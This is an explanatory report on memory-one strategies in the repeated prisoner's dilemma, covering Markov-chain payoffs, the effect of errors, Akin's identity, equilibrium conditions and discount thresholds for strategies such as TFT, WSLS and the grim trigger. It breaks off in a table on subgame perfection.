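# Strategies that remember one round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: equilibrium and exploitation

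## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies that remember one round

In the prisoner's dilemma game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker later named it when he described the payoffs as prison sentences. It is now the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest.

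Most research concerns the repeated game, in which the same two players meet round after round and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A memory-one strategy uses only the last round, although a strategy could use the entire history of play. Memory-one strategies are simple enough to analyse with a four-by-four matrix, and they include several of the best-known strategies in game theory, such as tit-for-tat.

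Proofs show that a longer memory gains a player nothing against a known, fixed memory-one strategy, yet players with longer memories often do better in computer tournaments and in simulated evolution. To explain why both findings are correct, it helps to specify what a memory-one strategy is, how two of them produce a payoff, and what it means to do well against one.

### The game and its repetition

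The standard letters for the four payoffs are R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment). With the usual numbers, a player earns the following in one round.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Tan, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Payoff Control in Repeated Games*, define the dilemma by two conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player who cares only about the present round defects whatever the other player does. Because R exceeds P, both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The condition 2R > T + S matters only when the game is repeated. It makes steady cooperation better than taking turns defecting, which with the usual numbers gives each player (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 a round instead of 3.

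Many papers use a simpler version, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The game then depends only on the ratio of b to c.

Repetition alone does not make cooperation rational. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since the other cannot respond in a later round. Behaviour in the second-to-last round then cannot influence the last, so both players defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of Northwestern University course notes, presents the argument and then covers a game with no last round.

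One way to combine the payoffs of an endless game into a single number is to multiply the payoff of round t by δ^(t−1), where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and add the results. The discount factor can represent impatience, as the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, or the probability that the game continues after each round. In the second case, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.9 gives an average of ten rounds. Multiplying the sum by 1 − δ puts it on the scale of a single round, so mutual cooperation forever is worth 3.

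The alternative is the long-run average, which is the limit of the mean payoff over the first k rounds as k grows. Tan and colleagues cover both methods with one definition. They weight each round's payoff by the probability that the match reaches that round, then divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. A constant δ below 1 gives the discounted total. If the match never ends, every weight equals 1 and the result is the long-run average.

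Results can depend on whether payoffs are measured by their long-run average or discounted. Suppose one player always defects, while the other cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The long-run average is exactly 1, because one round doesn't affect the average of an infinite match. With δ = 0.9, the defector's discounted payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and with δ = 0.5 it is 3, the same as from steady cooperation. Results about long-run averages therefore apply to very long relationships and may fail in short ones.

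### A strategy as four probabilities

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, write a memory-one strategy as five probabilities. The first, p0, is the probability of cooperating in round one. The other four (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round, with the player's own move first. For example, pCD is the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which they cooperated and their opponent defected.

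The six strategies below come up often. Their vectors follow *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), except for the grim trigger's, which follows *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), which uses the same form. The first moves are the conventional ones.

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
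|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | C | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tit-for-tat (TFT) player copies the opponent's last move. A generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability x. Baek and colleagues set x = 1 − c/b in the donation game, where b is the benefit of cooperation to the recipient and c is its cost to the donor. A player therefore forgives two defections in three on average when b = 3c.

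A player using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) counts payoffs of 3 and 5 as wins and payoffs of 0 and 1 as losses. The player repeats the last move after a win and changes it after a loss, and so cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. A grim-trigger player cooperates until either player defects, and then defects for good. The player's own accidental defection also triggers this.

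Some of these rules use less than one full round of memory. ALLC and ALLD use none. TFT and GTFT are reactive, which means they depend only on the opponent's last move, so pCC = pDC and pCD = pDD. A self-reactive rule depends only on the player's own past moves. An example is (1, 1, 0, 0), which Wang and Lin call Repeat, where the player repeats their own last move. WSLS and the grim trigger depend on both players' last moves.

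When the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the player randomises in every round, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy. A mixed strategy, as the term is used here, is a single random draw before the match. For example, the player might toss a coin to choose between ALLC and ALLD and then keep to the result. An opponent can learn that result by watching one round. If the player instead randomises every round with probabilities the opponent already knows, watching reveals nothing more about the strategy. Papers use these terms differently, and the "mixed strategies" in Wang and Lin's title are behavioural strategies as defined here.

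A strategy is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1. One round has four possible outcomes, and a deterministic rule must pick one of two moves after each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. Two rounds have 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. With a memory of n rounds, there are 4ⁿ possible histories, as Nowak notes, and therefore 2^(4ⁿ) rules. For three rounds, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. These counts leave out the opening moves, which would multiply them.

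The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of rounds remembered, which explains much about the literature. A researcher can list all 16 one-round rules on a page and play each against every other. A computer can still list all the two-round rules. With three rounds, there are too many rules to go through one at a time, so researchers must sample them or prove results about them.

### From two strategies to a payoff

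Two players use memory-one strategies p and q. Each round ends in CC, CD, DC or DD, with player 1's move written first. Neither player looks further back than the last round, so the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the last one. This makes the sequence of outcomes a Markov chain.

The outcome CD from player 1's side is DC from player 2's side, which is easy to overlook. So after CD, player 1 cooperates with probability pCD and player 2 with probability qDC. They choose independently, so the chance that both cooperate next is pCD × qDC. Repeating these steps for every pair of current and next outcomes gives the transition matrix M.

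| Last outcome | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | pCC·qCC | pCC·(1 − qCC) | (1 − pCC)·qCC | (1 − pCC)·(1 − qCC) |
| CD | pCD·qDC | pCD·(1 − qDC) | (1 − pCD)·qDC | (1 − pCD)·(1 − qDC) |
| DC | pDC·qCD | pDC·(1 − qCD) | (1 − pDC)·qCD | (1 − pDC)·(1 − qCD) |
| DD | pDD·qDD | pDD·(1 − qDD) | (1 − pDD)·qDD | (1 − pDD)·(1 − qDD) |

Each row of M adds up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the four outcomes in one round by M gives their probabilities in the next. A stationary distribution v = (vCC, vCD, vDC, vDD) is a set of probabilities that this multiplication leaves unchanged, so vM = v. When there is only one such distribution, its entries are the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a very long match. Player 1's long-run average payoff is then R·vCC + S·vCD + T·vDC + P·vDD. For player 2, S and T swap places.

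An example from Wang and Lin can be worked out by hand. Player 1 uses (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and player 2 uses ALLC, which never defects, so only CC and DC can occur. Let x be the share of rounds that end in CC. Player 1 cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC and 0.2 after DC, so x = 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. Player 1 averages 3 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 3.67, while player 2 averages 3 × 2/3 = 2.

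The first move did not affect this calculation, but it sometimes matters. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws the four outcomes as points, with an arrow wherever one outcome can follow another. If there is just one set of outcomes that play can enter but never leave, play ends up there from any start, and the opening round has no effect on the long-run average. If there are two or more such sets, the opening round can determine which one play ends up in. According to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), the stationary distribution is unique for the vast majority of strategy pairs.

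The exceptions include some famous strategies. Two TFT players who both open with cooperation earn 3 a round forever. If both open with defection, they earn 1 a round forever, and if they open differently, they swap roles every round and average 2.5. Repeat is more extreme, since a player who opens with C behaves as ALLC and one who opens with D behaves as ALLD. Wang and Lin used an automated solver to show that Repeat is the only memory-one strategy whose long-run payoff depends on its opening move against an opponent whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1.

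Deterministic rules without mistakes are where most of the trouble arises. As Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, explain, play between two such rules ends in a repeating cycle, and the stationary distribution need not be unique. Their model also has a formula for discounted play:

v = (1 − δ) · v0 · (I − δM)⁻¹

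Here v0 holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in round one, and I is the identity matrix. The payoff formula stays the same. The opening round has some weight in the payoff for any δ below 1, but that weight shrinks as δ approaches 1. For example, if two TFT players with δ = 0.9 open differently, the one who defects first gets 2.63 and the other gets 2.37, though both would average 2.5 in an endless match.

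### What mistakes do

People and machines sometimes fail to carry out the move they intended, so Baek and colleagues assume that every intended move turns into its opposite with a small probability ε. A cooperation probability of 1 becomes 1 − ε, and a probability of 0 becomes ε. With ε = 0.01, WSLS changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). Any outcome can now follow any other, so the stationary distribution is unique and the first move no longer affects the long-run average.

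If two TFT players are cooperating and player 2 defects by mistake, the outcome is CD. In the next round player 1 copies the defection and player 2 copies the cooperation, so the outcome is DC. The players keep alternating between CD and DC until another mistake happens. An accidental cooperation returns them to CC, while an accidental defection moves them to DD, where they stay until the next mistake.

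When two TFT players make mistakes, the four outcomes are equally common over a long match. Without mistakes, each outcome has exactly one predecessor: CC follows CC, DC follows CD, CD follows DC, and DD follows DD. Mistakes are equally likely for either player and either move, so the columns of the transition matrix sum to 1, as the rows do. A four-state chain with this property spends a quarter of its time in each state. The average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Two players who toss a coin every round earn the same, a comparison that also appears in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*.

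As long as mistakes happen at all, the long-run average is 2.25. Making them rarer only lengthens the spells. When each player slips in 1% of moves, at least one of them slips in about 2% of rounds, so a spell of cooperation lasts around 50 rounds before a different pattern begins.

WSLS players recover much faster. Suppose again that player 2 defects by mistake, giving CD. Player 1 earns 0, which counts as a loss, and switches to defection. Player 2 earns 5, which counts as a win, and keeps defecting. The next outcome is therefore DD. Both players earn 1, which also counts as a loss, so both switch to cooperation. The pair is back at CC two rounds after the mistake.

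These figures come from solving vM = v for players who meet a copy of their own strategy, with ε = 0.01 and the usual payoffs. GTFT forgives with probability 1/3.

| Both players use | CC | CD or DC | DD | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT (x = 1/3) | 94.3% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 2.97 |
| WSLS | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.95 |
| TFT | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 1.04 |

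GTFT players earn slightly more than WSLS players, although mutual cooperation is slightly less frequent among them, because they earn more while returning to cooperation. WSLS players return through mutual defection, where each earns 1, while GTFT players mostly pass through rounds in which only one player defects and the two payoffs average 2.5.

The bottom row shows that changing one number can make a large difference. As Baek and colleagues point out, grim trigger and WSLS differ only in their response to mutual defection. WSLS players cooperate after it and grim-trigger players defect, so a single mistake between two grim-trigger players ends cooperation more or less permanently.

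In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) calculated how often two players using the same rule cooperate as mistakes become vanishingly rare, for all 16 deterministic rules. Only ALLC, WSLS and (1, 1, 1, 0) keep the pair fully cooperative. TFT players cooperate half the time and grim-trigger players never do. Without mistakes, TFT, WSLS and grim-trigger pairs all cooperate in every round. So the ranking of memory-one strategies depends heavily on whether a model includes errors, and a result that assumes perfect play may not hold when there is a small amount of noise.

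### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitation

A best response to a given strategy is one that earns the player the most possible against it, regardless of what the opponent earns. Wang and Lin find that ALLC is a best response to the strategy (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) from the worked example, even though ALLC earns only 2 while the opponent earns 3.67. ALLD would earn more than the same opponent, 1.67 against 0.83, but less than ALLC would.

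Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two ALLD players are always in equilibrium, because no strategy does better than defecting against an opponent who always defects. Whether a cooperative pair is in equilibrium depends on the payoffs and on δ. In principle, each strategy must be compared with every alternative, including rules with a very long memory, but a theorem on memory shortens the search considerably.

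Nash equilibrium has a known weakness in repeated games. Two TFT players who never slip cooperate in every round, so the pair would count as a Nash equilibrium even if their planned responses to a defection were against their own interest. Subgame perfection requires the two strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The requirement matters in practice once mistakes are possible, because slips will eventually produce all four outcomes.

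In discounted games, a pair of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if neither player can gain, after any history, by deviating once and then returning to their strategy (University of Toronto lecture slides). With memory-one strategies, all histories that end in the same outcome lead to the same behaviour, so it is enough to test both players after CC, CD, DC and DD. Jones and Zhang (2004) applied subgame perfection to players with one round of memory and derived two classes of equilibria with varying degrees of cooperation.

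A partner strategy never defects first and is a best response to itself, so full cooperation is an equilibrium between two players who use it. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent in the long run. Murase and colleagues find four rivals among the 16 deterministic rules: TFT, the grim trigger, ALLD and (0, 0, 1, 0). None of them is among the three rules that maintain full cooperation with a copy of themselves despite rare mistakes, so a player who remembers one round and doesn't randomise can't combine a rival's protection with reliable cooperation.

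A player can outscore an opponent, meaning earn more than the opponent does, without exploiting them. Exploiting an opponent means earning more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, at the opponent's expense. With the usual payoffs, that is an average above 3 per round.

ALLD can outscore an opponent without exploiting it, that is, without averaging more than the 3 a round that mutual cooperation gives. Against ALLC it does both, earning 5 a round to the opponent's 0. Against GTFT with x = 1/3, ALLD meets cooperation in one round out of three and averages 2.33 to GTFT's 0.67, so it clearly outscores GTFT but earns less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Against WSLS the outcomes alternate between one-sided and mutual defection, so ALLD averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and WSLS averages 0.5. ALLD wins by a large margin but does no better than it would under mutual cooperation. If T were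 5.5, ALLD would average 3.25 against WSLS, which would count as exploitation.

A player who exploits an opponent always outscores that opponent. The two players together earn at most 2R = 6 in any round, so if one averages more than 3, the other must average less. But a player can outscore an opponent without exploiting them, and tournaments and theorems can seem to disagree when a reader takes a winning margin as evidence of exploitation.

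### Two meanings of "Markov strategy"

Many authors call memory-one strategies Markov strategies because they produce a Markov chain. Tan and colleagues, for instance, use "Markov" for rules that depend only on the latest round. In economics the term usually means something else, and confusing the two meanings leads to wrong conclusions about cooperation.

*Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives the economists' definition of a Markov strategy, which depends only on payoff-relevant past events, meaning those that still affect what the players can do or earn. In a shared fishery, such a strategy can depend on the number of fish left, but not on who overfished last year, except through the effect on that number. If two histories leave the players with the same choices and the same preferences over what follows, a Markov strategy must treat them alike. A Markov perfect equilibrium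 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all players use Markov strategies.

Under this definition, a Markov strategy in the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot respond to past play, because the payoff table is the same in every round and past payoffs are a fixed sum that no later move can change. According to course notes from MIT (2017), the Markov perfect equilibria of a repeated game are therefore the equilibria of the one-shot game, played again each period. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defection in every round. TFT, WSLS and the grim trigger, the standard examples of Markov strategies in the other sense, do not qualify, because the last outcome affects future payoffs only through the players' own decision to respond to it.

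Maskin and Tirole call it "bootstrapping" when each player conditions on something only because others do the same. Cooperation between two WSLS players is an example, since each has reason to condition on the last outcome only because the other does.

Economists have several reasons for setting such strategies aside. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, list simplicity and sharp predictions among them, while noting that punishment strategies greatly enlarge the set of possible equilibria. They also give a more principled argument. They prove that only equilibria that are Markov in the economists' sense survive when players have small private reasons to prefer one action over another, only one player moves at a time, and all players except possibly one have limited memory of the past. The proof does not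 extend to games with simultaneous moves, where two players can reinforce each other's attention to the past. Since the prisoner's dilemma is such a game, the result gives no reason to dismiss memory-one cooperation in it.

From here on, "Markov strategy" means a memory-one strategy, a rule that responds to the outcome of the previous round, whether or not that outcome is payoff-relevant.

### Proofs, simulations and experiments

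Claims about these strategies rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof can cover every possible opponent, but only under its assumptions about discounting, mistakes and what the players know. It can show that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium without showing whether players would come to play them.

Simulations and tournaments address that gap by matching many strategies against each other, and in simulated evolution the successful ones spread. The results depend on the settings. In Nowak's simulations with memory-one strategies, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas when the population was 100 and mutation was rare. With the same strategies and games, payoffs reached the maximum in every game when the population was 1,000 and mutation was frequent.

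Laboratory experiments show how people play for real stakes, but only over a limited number of rounds, and the experimenter sees the moves and has to infer the strategy behind them. Experiments can still test a theory's assumptions directly. Vespa and Wilson (2017) had subjects play a range of simple games, starting from a modified prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoff-relevant state could change. The subjects responded to the recent history as well as to the state, as a memory-one player does, whereas a Markov player in the economists' sense would respond only to the state.

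## Proofs about equilibrium: which one-round strategies sustain cooperation or defection

A strategy that never defects first sustains cooperation if no opponent can earn more than R against it. The possible opponents are too numerous to test one at a time, so Ethan Akin's *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses an equation that holds for any memory-one player, whatever the opponent does. The equation reduces the question to a few inequalities that a reader can check by hand.

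### Akin's identity

Suppose player 1 uses the memory-one strategy (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) and player 2 does anything at all. In any given round, player 1 cooperates with probability vCC + vCD, because those are the two outcomes in which player 1 cooperates. In the following round, player 1 cooperates with probability pCC·vCC + pCD·vCD + pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD. Between the two rounds, player 1's chance of cooperating therefore changes by

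(pCC − 1)·vCC + (pCD − 1)·vCD + pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD.

Now add up these changes over the first n rounds. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves only the difference between player 1's chance of cooperating at the end and at the start. That difference is at most 1, so the average change per round is at most 1/n, which shrinks to zero as the match goes on. The long-run shares of the four outcomes must therefore satisfy

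(pCC − 1)·vCC + (pCD − 1)·vCD + pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD = 0.

This is Akin's identity, although Akin credits the short proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. It means that player 1 switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, because player 1 must switch back before switching in the same direction again. Geometrically, the vector of outcome shares is orthogonal to p − (1, 1, 0, 0), where (1, 1, 0, 0) is Repeat, the strategy of repeating one's own last move.

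The earlier example of (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) against ALLC satisfies the identity. Two thirds of rounds ended in CC and one third in DC, and −0.1 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0. The payoffs don't appear in the identity, so it holds in any repeated game with two moves.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose player 1 opens with cooperation and always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so pCC = 1. The vCC term disappears from the identity, which becomes

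(1 − pCD)·vCD = pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD.

Player 2's average payoff, π2, differs from R by

π2 − R = (T − R)·vCD − (R − S)·vDC − (R − P)·vDD.

Player 2 gains only in CD rounds, when player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. The identity limits how common those rounds can be compared with the rounds in which player 1 defects. Multiplying by 1 − pCD and substituting gives

(1 − pCD)(π2 − R) = [(T − R)·pDC − (R − S)(1 − pCD)]·vDC + [(T − R)·pDD − (R − P)(1 − pCD)]·vDD.

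If neither bracket is positive, no opponent can average more than R. A strategy that opens with cooperation is therefore a partner when

- pCC = 1,
- (T − R)·pDC ≤ (R − S)(1 − pCD), and
- (T − R)·pDD ≤ (R − P)(1 − pCD).

Two opponents are enough to show that these conditions are also necessary. ALLD never produces a DC round, so its payoff depends only on the bracket with pDD. An opponent who uses (0, 1, 1, 1) defects only after mutual cooperation and never produces a DD round, so its payoff depends only on the bracket with pDC. If either bracket is positive, the corresponding opponent earns more than R. The one exception is Repeat. It satisfies both inequalities because every term is zero, but a Repeat player who opens with cooperation never stops, so ALLD earns T in every round.

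Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, prove the same result and extend it to discounted games. They and Akin also single out the strategies that satisfy both inequalities strictly. Against such a strategy, an opponent can earn R only if both players cooperate in almost every round. When one inequality holds with equality, the pair is still in equilibrium, but an opponent can earn R while the partner earns less. This report uses "partner" for both cases, whereas Hilbe and colleagues use it only for the strict case.

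With the usual payoffs, the inequalities become pDC ≤ 1.5(1 − pCD) and pDD ≤ 1 − pCD. The table shows what the two test opponents earn per round against seven strategies that cooperate in the first round.

| Strategy | ALLD earns | (0, 1, 1, 1) earns | Partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| TFT | 1 | 2.67 | Yes |
| GTFT, x = 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 | Yes, with equality |
| GTFT, x = 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.08 | No |
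| WSLS | 3 | 0 | Yes, with equality |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | No |
| ALLC | 5 | 4 | No |

TFT is a partner in every prisoner's dilemma with long-run average payoffs. The only nontrivial condition it must meet is T − R ≤ R − S, which follows from 2R > T + S. WSLS is a partner only if T − R ≤ R − P. With the usual payoffs, both sides of this inequality equal 2, so WSLS meets the condition with no margin.

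For GTFT, the limit on forgiveness is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so a GTFT player can forgive at most a third of defections. Testing GTFT only against ALLD would give too high a limit. Against a player who forgives 40% of defections, ALLD averages 2.6 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but an opponent who defects, cooperates until both players have cooperated in the same round, and then defects again averages 3.08.

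Three deterministic rules keep a pair fully cooperative despite rare mistakes: ALLC, (1, 1, 1, 0) and WSLS. Only WSLS can be a partner, because players who use the other two keep cooperating after an opponent defects.

### Defection, alternation and indifference

The same method identifies the equilibria in which both players always defect. Suppose player 1 opens with defection and has pDD = 0. Player 2 can now gain only if player 1 sometimes returns to cooperation, which can happen only after DC. Comparing player 2's payoff with P instead of R gives the conditions

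- (R − P)·pDC ≤ (P − S)(1 − pCC), and
- (T − P)·pDC ≤ (P − S)(1 − pCD).

ALLD satisfies both conditions. With the usual payoffs, pDC can be at most 1/4, so a strategy can occasionally cooperate in response to an opponent's cooperation without making it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate. Two TFT players who open with defection also defect forever, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player can gain in a long match by cooperating once, which moves the pair to mutual cooperation or something close to it.

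Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, classify memory-one equilibria more generally. They look for strategies that no mutant can invade, and show that with strong selection in a large population these are the Nash equilibria. Every such strategy belongs to one of four classes. The table gives the conditions for the usual payoffs.

| Class | Definition | Further conditions for equilibrium | Payoff against a copy |
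|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators | pCC = 1 | pDC ≤ 1.5(1 − pCD) and pDD ≤ 1 − pCD | 3 |
| Self-defectors | pDD = 0 | pDC ≤ (1 − pCC)/2 and pDC ≤ (1 − pCD)/4 | 1 |
| Self-alternators | pCD = 0 and pDC = 1 | pCC ≤ 0.8 and pDD ≤ 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Equalizers | Opponent's payoff is fixed | None | Between 1 and 3 |

Self-alternators take turns defecting. For example, two players who use (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5) choose at random after they make the same move, until one cooperates while the other defects. From then on they swap roles every round and average 2.5 each. Both would prefer steady cooperation, which pays 3, but neither can reach it by changing strategy alone. Against this strategy, ALLC earns only 2 and ALLD earns 2.33.

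An equalizer player sets the four probabilities so that the opponent's payoff is the same whatever the opponent does. Every reply is therefore a best response, so any two equalizers, including two copies of the same strategy, are in equilibrium.

TFT and the grim trigger are missing from this classification, although both pass Akin's test. They have both pCC = 1 and pDD = 0, a combination that Stewart and Plotkin exclude because they assume players make mistakes at a rate that shrinks towards zero. With such mistakes, two TFT players average only 2.25, while ALLC earns almost 3 against TFT. Akin assumes that two cooperating players never defect by mistake.

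The share of strategies that satisfy these inequalities depends on the payoffs. In a donation game with b = 3c, about 71% of strategies with pCC = 1 satisfy the conditions for a cooperative equilibrium, and about 13% of those with pDD = 0 satisfy the conditions for a defecting one. With b = 1.5c, the shares are 21% and 30%. Random mutation is more likely to produce a strategy from a larger class, so class size is one influence on which equilibria evolve.

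### Strategies that react only to the opponent

For reactive strategies, *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) gives a complete list of symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. The result covers games with any finite number of moves, provided the payoffs are additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part set by the player's own move and another set by the opponent's. The donation game is additive because cooperating costs c and receiving cooperation brings b, whatever else happens in the round.

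A reactive strategy in the donation game needs only two numbers, the probability pC of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and the probability pD of cooperating after the opponent defects. Suppose an opponent cooperates in a share y of rounds, in whatever pattern. The reactive player cooperates with probability pC after each of those rounds and pD after the others, so the opponent earns

b·[y·pC + (1 − y)·pD] − c·y = b·pD + y·[b(pC − pD) − c].

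The opponent's payoff depends only on the share y and is linear in it. The opponent does best by always cooperating if b(pC − pD) is greater than c, and by always defecting if it is less. If the two are equal, every opponent earns the same.

A reactive strategy is in equilibrium with itself only if two copies end up using moves that are best responses. That leaves three classes, shown here for b = 3 and c = 1.

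- **Cooperating:** pC = 1 and pD ≤ 1 − c/b = 2/3.
- **Defecting:** pD = 0 and pC ≤ c/b = 1/3.
- **Indifferent:** pC − pD = c/b = 1/3.

The three classes form a single path on a graph with pC on the horizontal axis and pD on the vertical. The path starts at ALLD (0, 0), runs along the bottom edge to (1/3, 0), and then rises diagonally to (1, 2/3), the most forgiving GTFT that is still an equilibrium. It then goes down the right-hand edge to TFT (1, 0). No other point in the square is a symmetric equilibrium.

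| (pC, pD) | ALLC earns | ALLD earns | A copy earns | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), TFT opening with C | 2 | 0 | 2 | Cooperating |
| (1, 2/3), GTFT | 2 | 2 | 2 | Cooperating |
| (1, 0.8) | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | No |
| (0.5, 1/6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| (0.3, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | Defecting |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1 | No |

The strategy (0.9, 0.1) is close to TFT and rewards cooperation strongly, but is not an equilibrium. Two copies cooperate only half the time, because each keeps reacting to the other's random defections. Either player would earn 1.7 instead of 1 by switching to ALLC.

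The general theorem gives one class of strategies for each non-empty set S of moves. A player using a strategy in that class responds to a move in S only with moves in S. An opponent who repeats one move forever earns the same payoff for every move in S, and no more for any move outside S. If play could settle outside S, the opening moves must also lead both players into S. This is why TFT is an equilibrium here when both players open with cooperation but not when both open with defection. Any opponent who ends up using only moves in S is playing a best response, however many rounds they remember.

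A game with three moves can have up to seven classes. Lesigang and colleagues analyze a donation game with a third move that can represent costly punishment. They find that no equilibrium consists of mutual punishment alone, and that the option to punish makes the conditions for cooperation easier to meet.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because with these payoffs defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An opponent's score then depends on when it defects as well as how often. An opponent that times its defections well could therefore earn 3.08 against an overly generous GTFT player, while ALLC would earn 3 and ALLD 2.6.

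### How patient the players must be

In a discounted game, the gain from a defection comes now and the punishment comes later, so players must care enough about the future. Hilbe and colleagues derive a discounted version of Akin's identity, from which the partner conditions become

- (T − R)(1 − δ + δ·pDC) ≤ δ(R − S)(1 − pCD), and
- (T − R)(1 − δ + δ·pDD) ≤ δ(R − P)(1 − pCD).

Setting δ = 1 gives the earlier conditions. For deterministic strategies, following play after a single defection is an easy way to find the same thresholds.

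Against a grim-trigger player, a defector earns T once and P in every later round. This is no better than earning R in every round if (1 − δ)T + δP ≤ R, which is equivalent to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Against TFT, a player can also defect once and then cooperate, earning T, then S, before mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds is at least as good if T + δS ≤ R + δR, so δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) and also meet the grim trigger's condition.

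A player who deviates from mutual cooperation against WSLS earns T, then P in one round of mutual defection, before cooperation resumes. Deterring this deviation requires T + δP ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

| Strategy | Lowest δ, usual payoffs | Lowest δ, donation game with b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| TFT | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| WSLS | 1 | 1/2 |

With the usual payoffs, WSLS can't sustain cooperation in any discounted game. A defector loses exactly as much in the following round of mutual defection as the defection gained, so any discounting makes the punishment too small. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, WSLS can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half.

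If any strategy, however long its memory, can sustain full cooperation at a given level of patience δ, the grim trigger can too. After a single defection, a player can always secure at least P in each later round by continuing to defect, and a grim-trigger opponent allows no more than that.

Discounting also lowers the limit on forgiveness. According to *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, ALLD earns (1 − δ + δx)·b against GTFT in the discounted donation game, while GTFT earns b − c against itself. Forgiveness x can therefore be at most 1 − c/(δb). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.63, compared with 0.67 without discounting.

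Other equilibria also have discounted versions. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* gives conditions for five classes of memory-one equilibria. All five remain equilibria if one player moves first in each round and the other responds.

### Punishments that players would carry out

These thresholds only ensure that nobody wants to be the first to defect. Subgame perfection also requires that each player want to follow the strategy after a defection. The table shows the effect of a single deviation from TFT after each of the four outcomes, with the usual payoffs. Payoffs are discounted averages per round.

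| Last outcome | Following TFT earns | Deviating once earns | TFT passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 5/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| CD | 5/(1 + δ) | 3 | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| DC | 5δ/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
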